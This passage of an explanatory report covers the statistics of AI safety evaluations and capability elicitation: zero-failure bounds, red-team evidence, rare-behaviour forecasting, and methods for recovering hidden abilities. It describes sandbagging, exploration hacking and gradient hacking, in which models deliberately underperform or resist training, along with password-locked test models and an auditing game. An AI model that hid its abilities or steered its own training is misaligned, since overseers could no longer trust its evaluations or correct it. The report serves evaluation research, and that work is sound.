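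Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 could still produce harmful outputs at a rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Over a million similar uses, that would mean about 5,700 harmful outputs, compared with about 58,000 at the 5.8% bound from 50 trials. To lower the bound to one harmful output per million uses, testers would need about three million trials with no harmful output.

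The bound gets looser when testers watch for several behaviours at once, because each extra bound is another chance to be wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard correction. If $M$ is the number of behaviours, $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error and $n$ is the number of trials, the bound for every behaviour that never appeared is about $\ln(M/\alpha)/n$. With 520 trials and ten behaviours, it rises from 0.57% to about 1.0%. Testers have to include every behaviour they were looking for in $M$, because counting only those that failed to appear would make the bound too low.

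### Ten attempts at each of fifty tasks

The developer in the earlier invented example gave a model ten attempts at each of 50 network-intrusion exercises, and the model failed all 500. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.6% if the attempts were independent, but attempts at the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together because they involve the same obstacles.

Suppose that a model succeeds half the time on 2% of all possible exercises and never succeeds on the rest. Its overall success rate is 1%. If the developer ran 500 different exercises once each, the chance of seeing no successes would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If the developer instead ran 50 exercises ten times each, there would be no successes whenever the sample contained none of the exercises the model can solve, which has a chance of $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The second test is therefore far more likely to show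 no successes, although both tests consist of 500 attempts.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, all 500 attempts count as independent. When $\rho$ is 1, the ten attempts always agree, so the developer has only 50 independent trials and the limit rises back to 5.8%. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.5, which makes the 500 attempts equivalent to roughly 92 independent ones. Kaur treats the formula as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

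Published results often leave out what a reader would need for this correction. Kaur's example is the document that Anthropic released with Claude 2. For four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses, and readers can't calculate it from the published numbers.

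Repeated attempts measure how a model's responses vary on a single input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

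Sampling one wording many times reveals little about other wordings, though. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of 309 of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective paraphrase. A developer who has 500 runs and wants to know how a model behaves across varied use should probably run 500 different tasks.

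### How far a clean result should change a belief

A confidence bound rules out some rates, but a decision-maker also needs to know how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces harmful output at rate $p_u$, with an acceptably safe one, which does so at a lower rate $p_s$. The unsafe model gives a clean result with probability $(1-p_u)^n$ and the safe one with probability $(1-p_s)^n$. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

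$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 would be strong evidence of safety.

For rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 and 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77. Somebody who initially thought there was a 50% probability that the model was unsafe would lower it to about 44%. This change is small for a perfect score on a standard benchmark because even the unsafe model would give a clean result 59% of the time.

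Common harms are much easier to test for. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the safe rate 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 cut them tenfold. To reduce the odds by a factor of $F$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln F}{p_u - p_s}$$

prompts, so when both rates fall tenfold, the test has to be ten times as large.

How large $F$ should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator should approve the release only if the test reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. If the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, that takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

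At some point the benchmark becomes too large to build. Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 independent prompts. Even a clean result on all of them would halve the odds only if the unsafe rate in question were at least about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, or one in 72,000. Rarer behaviour would need a larger benchmark, which a company with enough computing power might be able to build. But a behaviour that occurs once in 72,000 uses would occur about 14 times in a million, so the difficulty starts with behaviours frequent enough to occur in a popular product.

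These figures also depend on the hypotheses being compared. Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate because safety reports often claim improvements of that size. If the safe model never misbehaved, the ratio for 520 prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the limiting rate would fall by half. A clean result would then be somewhat better evidence, though still weak for rare harms.

### A clean result against a single harmful output

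If exactly one of the $n$ prompts produces harmful output, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

With the same 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, $\Lambda_1$ is 1.54, so one harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54. A clean result divides those odds by only 1.3, which makes it weaker evidence. For rarer harms, a clean result barely changes the odds, while a single harmful output nearly doubles them.

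The order reverses for more common harms. Kaur calculates that on 520 prompts, with the safe rate again half the unsafe one, a clean result becomes the stronger evidence once the unsafe rate exceeds about 0.13%. A clean result is strong evidence when a model that misbehaves often would almost certainly have been caught. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about seven in a million.

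Kaur also says that at an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one harmful output. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and the safe one two or three, so a single harmful output suggests the model is the safe one. By Kaur's formula, one harmful output counts against the model only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a harmful output that counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%, a rather narrow range.

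These comparisons concern how often a model does something. A reproduced success is much stronger evidence against a claim that the model cannot do it at all. If the testing procedure reports a false success one time in a hundred, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about a hundred. A test with no successes would barely change those odds if even a capable model would succeed very rarely.

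### What a failed red-team attack is worth

Red-teamers adapt as they go, so they have no fixed set of prompts to count. Kaur extends the same reasoning to red-teaming by treating a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial would have to start without anything learned from the first, for example with a different expert.

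Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it gets harmful output from an acceptably safe one. If $n$ independent campaigns all come back with nothing, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9 and cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A benchmark with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.85, one failed campaign gives a ratio of only two thirds. Five failed campaigns at these rates cut the odds by a factor of about 7.6, which is less than one does at the first pair of rates.

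Both procedures succeed against 90% of unsafe models. Red-teamers commonly report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, which would be the same for both. This rate doesn't show how often attacks are also counted as successful against models that pose no real danger. That can happen if, for example, the scoring treats any answer that names a toxic chemical as harmful. If attacks were counted as successful equally often against safe and unsafe models, a failed campaign would be no evidence that a model is safe.

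To estimate $q_1$, a red team needs to try its methods on a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that success rate, it is hard to weigh a report that experts attacked a model for several weeks and found nothing.

The other rate, $q_0$, is generally harder to estimate, but it matters less when the claim is that a model lacks a capability altogether. A model that cannot write a working attack can only "succeed" through a scoring error, and testers can catch most of those by running the attack. If $q_0$ is close to zero, the strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends almost entirely on the team's success rate in the positive control. If the team elicits the capability from half of capable models, each independent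 failure halves the odds that the tested model has it. This assumes that the capability is as easy to elicit from the tested model as from the control, which would be false if the tested model were deliberately underperforming.

### A formal test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a claim that a model lacks a capability as a standard hypothesis test. The developer chooses a safety threshold $p_0$, a success rate that would be too high. The test assumes that the model's true success rate is at least $p_0$, and the developer may reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so few times that the result would be improbable under it. "Absent" here means that the model's success rate is below $p_0$, which is a weaker claim than that the model can never succeed.

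With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% chance of error, the developer needs 299 trials without a success, or 473 with at most one. A test with 200 trials could not support the claim, whatever its outcome. A model can also fail the test even though its true rate is below the threshold. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. Such a test has low power, and the remedy is to run more trials and allow a few successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little power for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

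They also describe a sequential test, in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops as soon as it is decisive in either direction. This needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The tester has to fix the stopping limits in advance. A tester who kept rerunning the ordinary test until the model passed would eventually approve some dangerous models by chance.

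A developer who tests for several capabilities also has to correct for the number tested, as with Colombi and colleagues' bound. The simplest correction divides the permitted chance of error by that number. With ten capabilities, each would need 528 clean trials instead of 299.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Every method so far records only whether the behaviour occurred, but a model that refused may have been close to complying or nowhere near it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses how close the model came to predict, from a test of a few hundred queries, the worst case among many thousands.

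1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour.
3. Convert this to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
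5. Extend the line until the fraction is one in $n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst query.

If the line is $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$, then the forecast is

$$\hat{\psi}(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the forecast rises as deployment grows. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In many distributions, though not all, the highest values become rarer in roughly this way.

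Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries that asked Anthropic's models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The method overestimated more often than it underestimated, which is preferable for safety, but the 34% of forecasts that were too low would have given false reassurance.

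Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate that quickly. But a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any harmful response. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, so that harmful responses appear often enough to count. To correct for the alteration, they weight each sampled response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

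They then used estimates from 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, however, because they split the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. The group standing in for deployment was also only slightly more than twice the size of the group used for the estimates.

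Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic. The behaviour they forecast was starting a response with an offensive word. They used only 44 prompts to make each forecast, far fewer than the 900 behind Jones and colleagues' best figure, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. Still, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which is the dangerous direction. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend by model size.

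Schwarzer and Niekum give two causes for such errors. The first is the shape of the curve. If the highest scores climb faster than a straight line, the line will pass below them. The second is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. Drawing the line differently cannot fix this, because the scores on ordinary prompts may carry no information about the scores on the attacks.

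Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords outside the training set. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements that were not used in training.

### What the formulas assume

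The zero-event bound applies only to harmful outputs that the grader detects. If the person or program grading the outputs misses half the harmful ones, finding none in 520 prompts limits the true rate to about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Most large tests use other AI models as graders, and these make mistakes.

The most important assumption is that the test trials resemble deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves when, and only when, a user writes in Welsh. If the benchmark is entirely in English and a tenth of the product's uses are in Welsh, the benchmark will show no failures, however many prompts it contains, and the model will misbehave in 10% of real uses. The 0.57% bound still holds, but only for prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur points out more generally that finding no failures on one set of inputs puts no limit on the harm rate in another unless there is a separate reason to connect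 them.

Kaur also compared prompts from two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They might still represent deliberate attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

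Developers can sometimes use one test to cover several kinds of deployment. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show that an evaluator can use a shared sample for every setting, weighted to correct for the differences between them, if the evaluator knows how likely each input is in each setting. This works well when the settings overlap. When they do not overlap at all, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of settings. The guarantee does not cover any setting that nobody listed.

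Some safety claims also cover every input, not just the average one. Wu and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of systems, a finite number of tests from the outside cannot establish such claims. The errors can all fall within a tiny set of inputs that the evaluator never tries. If a system misbehaves on a thousand of a trillion possible inputs, random testing would need about a billion trials to find one of them.

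Ordinary users might never find one either, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, which their experiments did not cover. Once somebody finds a prompt that works and posts it online, others can copy it, and it will turn up more often than once in a billion queries.

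## Eliciting the most a model can do

Somebody with a better prompt or better software can often get a higher score out of a model than its testers did, so a test score is a lower bound. Let $s$ be the score that the testers obtained on a set of tasks, and $s^*$ the highest score that anyone could obtain from the same model by the means that the safety claim covers. The difference, $s^* - s$, is the elicitation gap. If the testers have good reason to think that this gap is no larger than some margin $m$, then

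$$s^* \le s + m$$

and the score gives an upper bound after all. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of intrusion exercises, and the developer has decided that 50% would be dangerous. The developer then needs a reason to believe that better elicitation would add less than 30 points. The score can't supply that reason. It has to come from an argument about the elicitation method and from experiments on how well the method works.

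### Ways to raise a score

Testers often start with a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. They can reuse it for many different tests. Then they add instructions, a few solved examples or the opening words of the answer they want to the prompt.

The effect of a prompt is hard to predict. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told several models to get general knowledge questions wrong and then tried to recover the right answers. Without any change to the weights, putting five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Instructing models to fail is unusual, but a 46-point increase would exceed the 30-point margin in the example above.

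Scaffolds and tools matter too, though clean measurements are rare. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how the losses from a poor set-up could compound. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, and uses public results to estimate how much of that score would remain under weaker settings. The estimates are 53% of the score with a weaker scaffold, 69% with poorer tools and 90% with less reasoning. Multiplying these by the paper's other factors leaves about 12% of the original score. But all three comparisons also switch to a different model, so they mix the effects of elicitation with ordinary progress between models, and the multiplication assumes that the factors are independent. The paper also cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which elicitation made much more difference on some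 agent tasks than the choice of model version did.

Published papers often leave out the settings a reader needs to judge the gap. In an audit of academic evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

Testers can also use more computing power, either for longer reasoning or for more attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, so the real increase is usually smaller.

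Testers can also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on worked solutions, called demonstrations, to make it more likely to produce those solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it works only if the model sometimes does well.

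Testers can also alter a model's internals directly by adding random noise to its weights, deleting some of the weights, or changing its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Researchers use the term "model tampering" for both these changes and fine-tuning.

### Standing in for a person or for the model

How hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on whose behaviour they are trying to bound. Redwood Research uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for cases where testers stand in for people who might misuse the model. New elicitation techniques need not put these testers at a disadvantage, because they can read the same published research as the people they stand in for.

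Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the concern that the model itself will behave differently in deployment. Testers replace the model with a version they have made as capable as they can, and treat that version's performance as the worst case.

Whether an evaluation needs fine-tuning depends on its purpose. A company that offers a model only through a website, where users cannot fine-tune it, could leave fine-tuning out of an estimate of misuse. But if the model might have held back during the tests, fine-tuning is one of the few ways to find out what it can do.

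### When prompting is enough

Redwood Research sets out what a developer would have to show to treat a prompted helpful-only model's score as an upper bound.

1. The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform. They include sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people, who may do worse than the model could.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of these.
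3. The ones it does not remove are unlikely to be present.

The list might be incomplete, and the test would not reveal what was missing. The claim about training holds only for behaviour that shows up during training. An aversion to harmful tasks will probably show up if the developer includes some harmful tasks. But a model that held back only on a few especially important tests could go through helpful-only training without holding back, so the training would not remove that behaviour.

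The developer therefore needs separate evidence that such selective sandbagging is unlikely. In a January 2025 essay, Redwood Research suggested checking whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. The last two checks help only when testers know roughly what score to expect. Redwood also judged that the models of the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. That judgement is now harder to rely on, because *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about that training, although they seldom carried out the plan.

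### When fine-tuning is enough

If a model might be sandbagging selectively, the developer can fine-tune it on the dangerous task itself or on a proxy for it. Redwood Research's argument for this method also has three premises.

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. When training penalises underperformance, it removes it.

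Developers rarely have a large collection of dangerous tasks. If they did, splitting it at random into a training set and a test set would seem to secure the first premise. With only ten tasks, they might train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model holds back only on a virology task in the test set, the training never includes a task on which it holds back. Developers may also keep the two sets separate on purpose, because training on the test tasks could teach the model a skill it lacked.

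Training a model on demonstrations of the same tasks used to test it may still not elicit its full ability, because the model might be able to distinguish its own text from text written by others. It could then imitate the demonstrations during training and underperform again when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to build the demonstrations by splicing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict who wrote the next word.

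Training penalises underperformance only if somebody can recognise it. Graders must be able to tell a mediocre attempt from the best the model could do, and people who write demonstrations must be able to perform at that level themselves. This may be impossible for a model that exceeds human ability. Training can also fail for weaker models that work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to work like a person could lower its score.

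Training should plausibly remove what it penalises. If a model fails because it reasons that it is being tested and should do badly, training can improve its results just by removing that reasoning. This is a simple change, like removing refusals, which takes very few examples. But Redwood Research lists several ways the training could go wrong. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and the developer may have too few. A model might underperform so rarely that correcting it would hardly improve its average result. Some abilities, such as learning over a month of continuous work, might not respond to training on short examples.

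The model might also interfere with training. Under reinforcement learning, it could use exploration hacking, which means avoiding the strategies that would earn a high reward so that training has nothing to reinforce. Under supervised fine-tuning, it would need gradient hacking, which means reasoning in a way that steers how training changes its weights. For example, it might arrange to fail badly whenever its goals changed, so that training would preserve them.

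### Hubinger's case for trusting fine-tuning

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, was more optimistic about fine-tuning. The essay classifies tests by what a tester has to assume about a model that might be trying to mislead. If the test involves no training, the tester has to assume that the model is not gaming it. If the tester first trains the model with reinforcement learning, they have to assume that there is no exploration hacking. If they use supervised fine-tuning, with training and test examples drawn at random from the same source, they have to assume only that there is no gradient hacking.

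Gradient hacking would require a model to predict how changes to its weights would affect its reasoning. Hubinger therefore expected this last kind of test to stay reliable until models are "well into the superhuman capability regime", except for models that can edit their own weights or record commitments in a database.

Redwood Research replies that "more boring failures" are the greater worry, such as too few demonstrations or demonstrations poorly suited to the model. The disagreement comes partly from Hubinger's example, a bank of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split at random. An answer key provides a correct demonstration for every question, and the random split makes the training questions resemble the test questions. There is no answer key for a long cyberattack on a network that nobody has attacked before. For tasks like that, the boring failures arise well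 before gradient hacking does, and researchers have since run into several of them.

### Password-locked models

To test whether elicitation recovers a hidden ability, researchers need a model they know has one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password, and compared the results with the models' performance with it.

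Supervised fine-tuning worked well when the demonstrations were good. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject also tended to recover hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

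Poor demonstrations did much worse. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many solutions it saw. On a task of explaining errors in code, even the reference answers left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. Greenblatt and colleagues say their results weaken the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's, which elicited dangerous skills from Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

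Reinforcement learning worked when the locked model already gave correct answers often enough. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming but much less in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never found a correct solution there. A model locked to produce random tokens learned nothing.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods. It tested them on password-locked models and on a harder kind made with circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its activations are disrupted when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the comparison found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could do so for writing code. Activation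 steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, failed on both. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

### The sandbagging game

Evaluators don't normally know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners reproduced that situation. A red team prepared ten models, five for a practice game and five for the final, some of which underperformed unless a password was present. A separate blue team had to identify which ones.

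Two of the five models in the final were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on almost everything. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was two-space indentation instead of four. The other three were harmless, but the red team had made them look odd. One overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked as if it should be far more capable than it was.

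At first, the blue team could read transcripts, vary prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. After 160 person-hours it had classified one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not one of the harmless three. The rules may have pushed the team towards extreme answers, because it had to express high confidence to win, but its evidence was also poor. Several harmless models improved with prompts that should not have helped, some by more than Cedar.

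The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained models on a single correct demonstration of a task. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and the team correctly changed its mind about Cedar. But it ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking puzzles. Training Oak on other tasks did not change its puzzle scores, so the team became less suspicious of it. The team finished with correct judgments on two of the five models.

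After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration of a hacking puzzle would have raised Oak's score on such puzzles by about 35 points. Oak is a clear example of a model that underperforms on the test tasks but not on the training tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training a model on one subject also unlocked its performance on others, but their models underperformed on all of those subjects.

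Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one demonstration raised even a harmless model's score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so the training must have done something besides undoing the lock. This ambiguity matters less for a developer who wants an upper bound than it did for the blue team, because the developer should use the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one.

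Taylor and colleagues trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero but recovered none of the hidden performance. Earlier researchers had more success with this method, perhaps because their training examples were closer to the tests. A developer who relies on a helpful-only model therefore can't assume that it has stopped underperforming just because it no longer refuses.

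The game had one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final were derived from Llama 3.3 70B. This sample is too small to estimate how often a method works. The tasks also had clear right answers, which makes good demonstrations easy to obtain.

### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the obvious alternative for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration. To test whether a model could resist this training, Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B to follow particular strategies for underperforming, then rewarded them for doing well.

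The outcome depends on how the training extracts information from rewards. In GRPO, the method they used, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. If all the attempts are the same, they all earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

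One model tried to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Since there were three wrong options, its answers varied, and training raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another model always aimed to pick the shortest option. It followed its rule less consistently than the first model did (80% of the time, compared with 95%), yet training did not raise its accuracy at all.

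Jang and colleagues also built models that underperformed only when the input contained a sign of a safety test. One model normally passed about 65% of a set of programming tests, but only about 20% when the code mentioned a tool that safety testers use. Reinforcement learning barely changed the 20% pass rate. A less thoroughly trained version of the same model recovered, so how well reinforcement learning restores performance depends on how firmly the model has learned to underperform.

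Supervised fine-tuning quickly undid the resistance. The programming model recovered fully after about 100 training steps on solutions from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Jang and colleagues kept only high-quality solutions, which may explain why they got better results than Greenblatt and colleagues did with solutions from Llama 7B. A weaker model can apparently provide good enough demonstrations if it sometimes succeeds and someone can discard its failures. If no available model or person can do a task, there would be no successful solutions to train on.

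Exploration hacking also has partial remedies. Hubinger suggests training on weak human demonstrations first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. Redwood Research suggests that people propose strategies to the model and check that it carries them out competently. Both remedies require someone who knows roughly what a good attempt looks like.

### Fine-tuning or internal changes

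Two groups in 2026 tried to recover hidden abilities by changing a model's internals in a few chosen places. Both report that this can work, but their results for fine-tuning are nearly opposite.

Le and colleagues compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with its activations when it underperformed. At a given layer, the difference between the two gives a direction $v$. They then replaced the activations $h$ with

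$$h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v$$

The middle term removes the activations' component along $v$, and the last term replaces it with $t^*$, the value along $v$ when the model is honest. The hidden ability returned quite suddenly once that value passed a threshold. This may be why simply adding a pattern had failed in earlier work, since an addition that falls short of the threshold has almost no effect.

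Niyigaba and colleagues trained small adjustments to some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They chose the heads whose activity became least coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperformed.

| | Password-locked models | Circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues: fine-tuning | 90–103% of the gap | at most 19% of the gap |
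| Le and colleagues: internal change | 94–101% of the gap | −11% of the gap |
| Niyigaba and colleagues: fine-tuning | 18–39% accuracy | 29–58% accuracy |
| Niyigaba and colleagues: internal change | 52% accuracy | 39–57% accuracy |
| Niyigaba and colleagues: prompting alone | 50–58% accuracy | 25–61% accuracy |

Le and colleagues report how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method closed, while Niyigaba and colleagues report the percentage of correct answers. Even allowing for the different units, the fine-tuning results conflict. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning unlocked the password-locked models almost completely but failed on circuit-broken models. In the other, it did poorly on password-locked models and comparatively well on circuit-broken ones.

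The choice of demonstrations may be part of the explanation. Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from a general knowledge test, but they took their locked models from Hofstätter and colleagues, whose models hide knowledge about weapons. With Oak, training on one kind of question failed to unlock another. The models also differ, since Le and colleagues made most of their own. When they tried their internal method on the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it closed 94% and 99% of the gap on two of them but only 44% on a third.

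Fine-tuning also gave inconsistent results. When Niyigaba and colleagues used it on models they had only told to underperform, it usually helped a good deal. But on one science test, Qwen3-32B averaged 77% over five runs with a standard deviation of 32 points. A developer who ran the procedure once could easily have got a low score and mistaken it for the model's limit.

In the password-locked models, the simplest methods did about as well as the most elaborate one. Writing the first words of the answer or adding five solved examples gave accuracies of 50% to 58%, compared with 52% for the trained adjustment. It seems unwise to rely on any single method, and the simple ones are worth trying even when better ones are available.

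Circuit-broken models also show how a convenient score can mislead. Le and colleagues applied their internal change to a released circuit-broken model and, judging only by which answer the model favoured, seemed to close 89% of the gap. But the text the model wrote was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent recoveries.

### Tampering with models that have unlearned

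Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by further training, which they call unlearning. If the knowledge is gone, elicitation should not recover it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in which eight unlearning methods had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

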